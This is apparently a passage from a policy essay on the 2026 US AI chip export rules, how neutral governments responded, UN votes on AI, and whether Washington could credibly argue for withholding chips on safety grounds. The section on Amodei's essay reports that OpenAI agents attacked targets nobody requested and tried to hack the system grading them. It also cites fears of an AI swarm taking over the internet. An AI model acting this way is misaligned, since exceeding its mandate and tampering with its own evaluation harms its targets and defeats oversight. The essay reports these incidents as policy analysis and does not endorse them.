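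Wong thought Singapore could manage a loss of transhipment trade, but was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity at more than 70 sites, according to The Straits Times. His offer extended an existing practice, since Singapore had already cooperated with an American inspection of Megaspeed's chips in June 2025. Singapore was still put on the list seventeen months after that inspection.

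Malaysia probably has the most to lose. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud projects, 35 percent of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Only 55 of its 117 approved data centres were operating in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), so more than half could still be waiting for equipment. The bank CIMB estimated that in the worst case the rule would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Investors were more alarmed, and shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data centre boom fell by nearly 20 percent in a day, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

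Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply because anyone who wants an American chip has to follow American rules. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," he said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The second finance minister told Bloomberg, "We will comply," in an interview carried by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

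After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry had data centre operators told not to host or provide services to any of the seven. But Johari did not accept the American account. He said he had seen no documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had traded the chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse". He also wanted the US to vet buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies planned to bring chips in. A treaty with a shared register of chip sales could meet that request with little effort.

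**Indonesia** defended its independence and offered to discuss US chip curbs. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), digital minister Meutya Hafid said the country was a friend of the United States, had always been nonaligned and used its chips lawfully. The newspaper's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a contest over which it has little control. It reported that an investment category made up largely of data centres brought in about US$10.7 billion between January and September, nearly 13 percent of all investment in the country.

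On November 27 Meutya announced three steps: a common position among ministries, stronger enforcement at home and talks with Washington about licences. As part of the enforcement, she urged data centres to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, according to JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). An AI treaty would depend on information about what customers are computing, which the American rule hardly requires.

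**Thailand** came closest to endorsing the rule's purpose. Vice Minister for Commerce Kirida Bhaopichitr told CNBC, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods", and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. She also said Thailand would talk to the Americans "to make sure that the chips are coming". Thailand had more than 60 data centres operating and about 30 under construction. In May, its investment board approved three data centre and hosting projects worth 913 billion baht.

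Chinese customers and owners matter a great deal to this boom. The bank OCBC estimated that projects with Chinese links made up 38.4 percent of approved data centre capacity in Thailand, according to Head Topics' *สหรัฐฯ ปิดกั้นการเข้าถึงชิป AI ในไทยและอาเซียน* (2026). Thailand will also need new law to carry out the scrutiny it has promised. In July it introduced export permits for goods with both civilian and military uses, but these so far cover only nuclear-related items, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand to tighten dual-use export rules to block WMD-related misuse*.

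**Brazil** was the least accommodating of the five, though not by much. Its government said the rule required authorization and was not a ban, and set up a task force under two ministers to measure its effects, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). It was also considering challenging the rule. But officials told reporters that the government was not greatly concerned, and they acknowledged how much control Washington has over the supply of these chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

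Neither Brazil's government nor ABES, the software industry association that represents about 2,000 companies, has put a figure on the investment at risk. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) thought the rule might affect a planned federal supercomputer, one of the projects that could need licensed chips. ABES complained that the rule could create unequal competition between Brazilian companies and the subsidiaries of American ones. Chen Hong raised the same objection to the ownership exemption in China, but ABES has no stake in Beijing's argument.

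According to *Exame*, Washington listed Brazil because its data centre sector is growing fast and Huawei runs cloud services there, and does not accuse it of deliberately diverting chips. If so, Brazil was listed partly for doing business with both the US and China, which is roughly what neutrality means. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, made a similar point about Southeast Asia in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. Governments there have welcomed data centre money from both powers, which makes them look friendly to each power's rival.

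### Compliance or acceptance?

On their face, these replies count against premise 4. No minister quoted above mentioned American dominance. The replies from Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore were mostly about diversion and what those countries were doing to stop it.

However, all five governments were addressing an agency that could penalise them. The rule's penalties for tolerating evasion include a lower status in the US export control system (Correio Braziliense, *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil*, 2026), and BIS considers cooperation when it decides on licences. Ministers therefore have the same reason to promise compliance whether they think the rule is fair or resent it. In terms of the earlier probability example, the promise is about equally likely in either case, so it should barely change an observer's view of what they think of the rule.

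Conduct that Washington has not asked for, or cannot easily see, would be more informative.

| What to watch | If a government only complies | If it accepts the purpose | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that domestic law covers | Only chips that Washington controls | All chips of similar power | Malaysia plans to cover only US-controlled chips |
| What data centres ask customers | Who they are and who owns them | Also what they are computing | Indonesia urges both questions |
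| Start of enforcement | After an American threat | Before one | Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 |
| Public argument | Licences and supply | Why the rule is right | Mostly licences and supply |

*Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) describes Johari's plan to legally require data centres to declare only those processors that are subject to US export controls. A government worried about what large numbers of chips can do would want to count Huawei's too. Malaysia's plan makes sense as a way to keep American suppliers happy, and Johari has not presented it as anything more.

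The Indonesian and Singaporean entries are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Indonesia may want to know about customers' work only because the American rule exempts systems that recommend products, and an operator has to know how a system is used to claim the exemption. Singapore's investigation concerned possible false declarations in server purchases, which any trading hub would want to punish. Washington had also been complaining about diversion through the region since 2023, so even early enforcement took place under some pressure.

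A government can also accept the American motive and still reject the rule. In the opinion article *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Juliana Antonelli (2026), who directs Brazil's Atlantos institute, called the national security justification serious and said no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries. But she objected that the rule signals distrust and makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power. A rule that gave Brazil a vote might answer her objection, but convincing her that chip denial was about safety would not, because she already partly accepts that.

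### Votes on AI at the United Nations

Governments can speak more freely at the UN, where American export officials do not decide on their licences. Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that the General Assembly agreed on August 26, 2025, to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Four recorded votes on related questions followed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the two from 2025, and a later United Nations record gives the count on the panel's membership.

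| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| 2025 | Further talks on military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Appointing the scientific panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russia's text on civilian AI (in committee) | 79 | 57 | 42 |

The United States voted against the first three. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the panel. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace told the assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to AP (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

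The panel vote shows how isolated Washington was, but it is limited evidence about neutral states in particular, since American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way. Supporting the panel also committed states to little, because its 40 experts assess AI's effects and risks and cannot stop a training run. About 70 of the assembly's 193 members did not take part. The nuclear vote is even weaker evidence of how states view American aims, because Russia, Britain and France also opposed that text.

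Russia's UN resolution on AI came closer to addressing dominance. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026) quotes Russia's deputy representative as saying that it warns against a few companies and states monopolizing AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. Brazil, India, Egypt and Qatar voted for it in committee along with China, according to *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (Nakanune, 2026). The full General Assembly is due to consider it in December.

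Brazil's vote came within days of its restrained reply to the chip rule. The vote may be no better a guide to Brazil's real opinion than the reply, because the text was non-binding and Brazil could support a line against monopoly without giving up any chips. Ninety-nine governments opposed the text or abstained. Some Western states disliked its passages on sharing technology, and others may have been put off by a list of sponsors that included Russia, Belarus and North Korea. A neutral state that judges a proposal partly by its sponsor would presumably also do so when the sponsor is American, which gives some support to premise 3.

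### China's offer

China wants a permanent institution that reflects this preference for inclusion. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would help developing countries develop their own AI and coordinate rules and technical standards. CNews reports that in September 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposing international governance would help some major powers keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

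China's organization has a clear appeal for a country like Indonesia because it offers a seat, while the American Exports Program offers a product. In July, Indonesia's deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, complained that his country was "nowhere" in the global supply chain and that the countries controlling such chains create the choke points, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (2026). He based this view on which parts Indonesia imports, not on US rhetoric about dominance.

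Joining the organization that China proposed to host in Shanghai would not give a government the chips that Chinese companies themselves rent in Malaysia. Like American schemes, the organization also invites suspicion that its sponsor will write standards to suit its own companies. Because a government could join without giving up American technology, even a long list of members would show little about which power they trust.

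### India and the Gulf

India has more reason than most countries to dislike a treaty that ranks them. It stayed out of the NPT partly because that treaty does so, and the Biden administration's chip export tiers left it outside the favoured group. Its vote for Russia's text is consistent with this history.

India has not avoided American technology, though. Its government has assembled a pool of more than 38,000 processors, mostly American designs, which it rents to Indian developers at subsidized prices. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains. This conduct, along with India's acceptance of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception in 2008, suggests that it objects more to being ranked low than to the ranking of states. If that is right, an AI treaty could win India's support by giving it a high rank, but this would confirm to other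 states that they can bargain for rank.

The Gulf monarchies have gone further in joining the American supply chain. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The following year the UAE and American companies announced plans for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about three times the present capacity of Singapore's data centres. Saudi Arabia's Humain also won US approval to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

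These governments had heard the American talk of dominance and paid to be on the winning side. That is good evidence that buyers care about access, but not that they would think it fair for the United States to deny chips to others. American chips have secured the Gulf states' cooperation on equipment and security, but not their votes. Qatar joined Pax Silica a month before India did and still voted for Russia's text. Saudi Arabia abstained rather than join the United States in opposing further talks on military AI.

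### What people say about Washington and Beijing

Surveys can separate trust from bargaining because respondents are not asking for a licence. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore runs the region's best-known one, the annual State of Southeast Asia survey. It samples people who follow public affairs rather than the general public. For the 2025 edition, the institute questioned 2,023 people from universities, business, government, civil society and regional organizations.

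About 47 percent of respondents were confident that the United States would "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance, and 37 percent were confident that China would. When asked which of the two the regional bloc ASEAN should choose if it had to align with one, 52 percent chose the United States and 48 percent chose China. In Malaysia and Indonesia, about seven in ten chose China. The year before, China had won overall by an even smaller margin.

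Malaysia complied quickly with an American rule, but the result on Malaysian opinion suggests that respect for Washington's motives was not the reason. Dependence on American chips is the simpler explanation.

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, about AI. Across those countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. A treaty whose judges were not all American and Chinese might therefore start with more goodwill than one run by a two-member Executive Council, as in the MIRI draft.

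Both surveys predate the Action Plan and the November rule, and neither included a question about withholding chips. They show that trust in Washington was already limited, but they don't measure how much the talk of dominance has reduced it since.

### Do access and price settle it?

A sceptic could say that neutral states judge an offer almost entirely by whether the chips arrive and what they cost, and the November replies mostly support this. Johari described compliance as a condition of purchase, Kirida wanted to be sure of deliveries, and Singapore negotiated for "trusted access". Indonesia asked for continued access for legitimate commercial use, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. Price also puts Washington at a disadvantage. An analyst told The Straits Times that cheaper Chinese models have won users around the world, including American businesses.

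Some American statements did get attention, but they were about supply. On November 20 Trump said that "whoever wins SI, wins", and threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Three days later, the paper's editorial called the tax a further danger to Indonesia. Malaysian officials had particular reason to worry, because the rule had just made American-owned data centres the easiest kind to equip, and Trump was now proposing to tax the companies that built them there.

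On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers not to deliver chip orders to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand while it worked out how to comply with the new rule. The pause may be short, and it was the company's decision. But all four governments had spent ten days offering cooperation, and their first experience under the rule was that cooperating did not bring deliveries. A country deciding whether to rely on a treaty's promise of supply is likely to give that week more weight than any slogan.

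Neutral states care about more than price, contrary to what the sceptic suggests. ABES complained about unequal treatment, Meutya insisted on nonalignment, and Antonelli objected to a foreign veto over Brazilian infrastructure. These complaints concern who decides and whether the same rule applies to American companies, which are the second and third tests of neutrality. Lower prices would not answer them, and they are not about rhetoric either.

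Premise 4 is weaker for neutral states than for China. Their governments have not publicly explained the chip rule as a bid for dominance, and they may not much mind if it is one. Their doubts about equal treatment and steady supply are better documented. They might therefore sign a treaty to get chips and then do little to enforce it. Malaysia may soon provide a little evidence on this, since its government expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. If the law counts every powerful chip in the country, whoever made it, Malaysia will have gone beyond what any American licence required.

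## Whether a later safety case could be believed

Premise 5 is that no available act would persuade other governments in time that the United States was withholding chips for everyone's safety. In 2026, Americans tried several times to win support for cooperation on AI risk. None of these attempts was a treaty offer, but they partly test the premise.

### A slowdown that depends on a lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12 by the head of Anthropic, made the most detailed case for slowing down. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to help build its successors, which was speeding up progress. And in the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take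 over the entire internet.

By "pacing" he means giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He does not mean stopping training. His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
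3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The third step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to Aditya Sinha's New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China too.

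Amodei's requests that the United States slow down and widen its lead are compatible, although Sinha calls the combination an unresolved tension. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If chip controls stretch the American lead from six months to a year, companies gain another six months for precautions.

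This makes sense in Washington, but to Beijing it means that China, which is already behind, has to be held back further so that the United States can be careful without losing its lead.

Amodei has a safety reason for holding China back. He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That is hard to reconcile with his own account of the summer, in which OpenAI's agents ran out of control and similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He proposes evaluators and common standards for American companies, but his remedy for Chinese companies begins with denying them chips. A neutral rule would withhold chips from any developer that ran those risks.

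### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to remarks from Global Times that Stan quotes. Asked about the essay on September 14, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The commerce ministry treated one executive's essay as evidence of national policy, although Trump attacked calls for a slowdown that same day. Jervis described this mistake of seeing another country as more united than it is.

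Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and objected to the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and tighter security against the theft of model weights. The last objection is weak, because any developer worried about misuse should protect its weights from theft by anyone. The newspaper also described Amodei as wanting to choke off China first and negotiate afterwards. He did not insist on that order, but it is a fair guess at how the plan would work in practice.

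The Chinese researchers interviewed by Global Times were more specific. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei is trying to slow China down while accepting that pacing will eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026), an American critic, raises much the same doubt about motive in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf thinks it good that Amodei warns about a race to the bottom, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

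These replies were mostly about the conditions attached to the slowdown. Guo also called on all parties to work together on AI. That is a stock diplomatic phrase, but it does not rule out a slowdown on equal terms.

Sinha gives another reason why talk of winning does harm. He describes a model of a two-player AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei is writing about this outcome.

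A simpler invented example shows the main incentives. The United States has paused, and China must decide whether to pause as well. Pausing is worth 0 to China. Sprinting gives it a 40 percent chance of winning a lead worth 100 and a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which is worth −200. Sprinting is then worth 40 − 30 = 10, so China sprints. If the lead were worth only 70, sprinting would be worth −2 and China would do better to pause.

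Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If Beijing believes them, it should value the lead more and find an agreement less attractive, whether or not it thinks Americans are sincere about safety. Signalling theory misses this effect because it treats a boast as evidence about the speaker, not about the value of leading in AI. The effect may be small, since Chinese officials surely make their own estimates of what AI is worth.

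According to Sinha, the laggard in the Leuven model stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. In the example above, chip denial would also work if it cut China's chance of winning below 30 percent. But Washington would have to keep the chance that low while China built up its own chip industry, whereas fear of a catastrophe doesn't depend on enforcing export controls.

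### The letter without a rival

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

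This request doesn't mention a rival, chips or an American lead, and it is smaller than Amodei's. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories want to be able to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. They acknowledged that no single company could realistically slow down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

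The letter would be a better opening for a treaty than the essay. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter by Falcucci to The Straits Times, explains part of the reason. A government is unlikely to negotiate after being called a grave danger, and it may be easier to agree on what everyone stands to lose than on what each side might gain. Falcucci also cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat. If that result carries over to AI, hostile language also makes it harder to persuade American voters to support a treaty.

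The employees addressed the July letter to their own government, and they neither offered Beijing anything nor gave up anything themselves. Amodei signed it too, and six weeks later he published his reasons for keeping China behind. A Chinese official who had taken the letter as a sincere appeal might well have started to doubt it then.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules to other countries, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*, the same group's scenario. The group expects domestic pacing to also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

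If that is right, a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than Amodei fears, so a sincere president would be more willing to try it. It would also be weaker evidence of sincerity, because a president who only wanted to stay ahead would lose less by slowing down. Even so, it would put American companies under a limit before anyone asked China to accept one, which neither the letter nor the essay did.

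### Two meetings and a dialogue

Trump received Xi in Washington in late September, about ten days after promising that the United States would stay ahead of "China, and all others". The US government then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American name for the dialogue is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the American account, both sides agreed to the term, but The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

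Both governments say they agreed to talk about AI, but they differ on what to call the talks. The name may matter later, because a dialogue about AI in general could spend years on subjects easier than superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether officials have held a formal session.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They reportedly reached an understanding that humans should keep control of military decisions. The US rule on rented computing power, announced three days earlier, took effect on the day they met.

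An optimist can point out that the meetings continued despite the slogan and the new restrictions. Beijing condemned the rule but still talked, much as Gorbachev negotiated with Reagan without waiting for him to take back his insults. On this view, premise 5 wrongly equates distrust with refusal to deal, when governments that suspect each other can start with small agreements and work up to larger ones. Even Amodei, who wants to keep China behind, welcomed the incident channel in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

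A pessimist would reply that the talks went well because they required so little of either side. Nothing announced in September or November caps training runs, allows inspections or changes who can buy chips. Both armed forces probably want human control of military decisions anyway, since generals don't want to lose control of their weapons. Biden and Xi had already agreed on the nuclear part in 2024. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

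The pessimist has the better case so far. The meetings show that American rhetoric does not prevent talks, but premise 5 is about belief, and neither government had to believe the other to agree to these terms. The pessimist's case would weaken if either government used the incident channel to report something embarrassing. Suppose an American model escaped its developer's control and Washington told Beijing before the newspapers found out. A government interested only in its own advantage would rather keep quiet, so the report would be a costly signal, though a modest one. Sending it would require no new treaty or technology.

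IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. Preparing verification would not restrain anyone yet, but it would let the two governments adopt a limit sooner if they later wanted one.

### Acts that would be hard to fake

A costly signal can persuade other governments only if they can see it and a later president would find it hard to undo.

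| Act | What an advantage-seeking government would lose | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on American developers | Time at the frontier | Officials could set the limit above anything companies planned to do |
| Foreign inspectors in American data centres | Secrecy about what its companies are training | The most important work could move elsewhere |
| Refusing chips to an ally over unsafe training | Sales and goodwill | The real reason could be a trade dispute |
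| Refusing chips to an American company over unsafe training | The output of one of its own developers | Officials could choose a company that hardly mattered |

The last act would be the most persuasive, because it would subject an American target to the kind of restriction that others resent. Current law is also least suited to it. Export controls apply at the border, so they cannot restrict an American company that buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas. Washington would need to require a domestic licence for large clusters, which is close to what the MIRI draft requires of every party.

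Abroad, BIS could do something similar much sooner. It could limit the November rule's exemption for American-owned data centres to owners whose customers pass safety tests before training very large models, and offer local owners the same terms. American companies would then have something to lose by training unsafely, at least in Johor. By blacklisting Anthropic in March 2026, the Pentagon showed that the government will penalise a leading American developer. For a safety treaty, though, the penalty would have to be for unsafe development and imposed under a rule that outsiders could read.

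Amodei moved towards binding limits in a November essay, which outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If Congress passed such a law, Beijing would see the United States place real limits on its own developers while still denying chips to China. That is better than export controls alone, but it would not give a careful Chinese developer any way to earn access to chips.

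The speed limit would also be hard for outsiders to check. According to Sinha, Amodei's model for it is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving itself. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Sinha also mentions the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. A limit on the computing power used in a training run is cruder than a speed limit, but it would be a better signal because inspectors would have something to count.

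Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. He is probably right that China would reject a deal that kept it in second place. But the experiment by Cebul and colleagues suggests that a strong state's threats are easier to believe than its promises to stop. Throttling would help only if China could see in advance what would end it, and the present controls set no condition for ending them.

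### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

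This has some value as a step in American policy. Two weeks earlier Trump had been calling the fear of AI a hoax, and Amodei notes that the Accord recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Auditors with good access might find problems that companies would otherwise hide. A foreign government could also reasonably take this as a sign that the administration wants at least some restraint.

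The commitment is a poor costly signal because a company can break it without breaking the law, and the reported terms give other countries no role in checking compliance. Karpf's criticism of Anthropic's evaluators also applies here. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Sinha adds that bank examiners work for the supervisor, not the bank, whereas an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish.

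In August, according to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) phoned Trump and stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator because they thought it would entrench the top three laboratories. Their companies all signed the Accord the following month, presumably because they expected it to burden them less than the self-regulator would have.

The earlier example of the observer gives a rough idea of the Accord's value as evidence. After hearing the talk of dominance and seeing the exemption for American companies, he was 14 percent confident that Washington's motive was safety. If a safety-minded government would arrange such an accord nine times out of ten, and an advantage-seeking one six times out of ten, the Accord would raise his confidence to 20 percent. The costly restraint in the same example would have raised it to 63 percent.

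Congress could make the Accord much more valuable by turning its terms into law, with penalties and published audits. So premise 5 is wrong if "available" means legally and technically possible. If it means likely under this administration, the premise mostly holds, because Trump has accepted promises from American companies but has not put a binding limit on those companies.

### If someone else made the case

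A new president could not take office before January 2029, which is far too late if Amodei is right to worry about the next 6 to 12 months. Beijing was already accusing Washington of containment under Biden, who did not use the slogan, and a new president who kept the chip controls would inherit most of that suspicion. The change would help most if the new president made an early concession, because other governments could then attribute the restraint to him and the old controls to his predecessors.

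The Congress elected in November 2026 takes its seats in January 2027, with Republicans in the minority in both chambers. It could pass a law along the lines Amodei proposes, which would be harder to undo than an executive order. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A formal treaty would also need two thirds of the Senate.

That high threshold has an advantage for other governments. A treaty that passed would have supporters in both parties, and Congress could make it hard to leave. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without its approval, although no court has tested that law. Such protection would address the fear that the next president will withdraw, which worries Malaysia at least as much as American motives do. Bipartisan support would not rebut the charge that the treaty is meant to contain China, since Democrats began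 the chip controls and many still want to keep China behind.

A proposal from other states would avoid some of these problems. Brazil or Indonesia has no lead in AI to protect, so other states would have little reason to suspect it of using safety as a pretext for keeping one. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines and technical means of verification, which would give such a group something concrete to propose. The group's terms would probably differ from American ones. Sinha, who considers India to be in third place, observes that every measure in Amodei's essay for slowing China also slows everyone else.

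American acceptance of such a proposal would also be better evidence than an American proposal, because a government that writes the rules can choose limits that suit its own companies, and it has less chance to do so when Brazil or India writes them. But the countries that drafted the treaty could not enforce it without the countries that make the chips, most of which are American allies. The United States would have to let others decide when American chips could be withheld, including from Americans. Kratsios has so far rejected every version of that arrangement.

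### After a serious accident

A serious accident might persuade governments more than any of these signals. If an AI system shut down hospitals in several countries, governments could judge the danger from the event itself rather than from American speeches. In the invented race, if China's estimate of the chance of losing control rose from 15 to 25 percent, the value of sprinting would fall from 10 to −10, even with the prize still at 100. China would then pause out of self-interest, whether or not it trusted Washington.

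The objection is strong, and history gives it some support. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, fear led governments to adopt a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in only five months, and the Soviet Union signed it. But they did not adopt a convention on the safety of countries' own nuclear power plants until 1994, and even that one relied mostly on reports and peer review.

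The Hugging Face attack was a small test of the same idea. Amodei found it persuasive, but warned that people would find it easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Trump did dismiss such fears. Governments may need to see much greater harm before they change policy, and by then the system responsible could be difficult to stop.

An accident could convince everyone that the danger is real and still leave them disagreeing about who should give up chips, partly because it would also matter whose system caused it. If it was a Chinese model, Washington would probably demand that China give up its chips, and Beijing could suspect the United States of exploiting a disaster to win the race. If it was an American model, other governments would ask why American companies should keep their chips.

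That argument would be easiest to settle if countries had already agreed on how to count chips and on what happens to any developer that loses control of a model. They could then apply those rules in the first weeks. Without such rules, the quickest tool available would be the existing American export controls, under which a company's access to chips depends largely on where it is headquartered.
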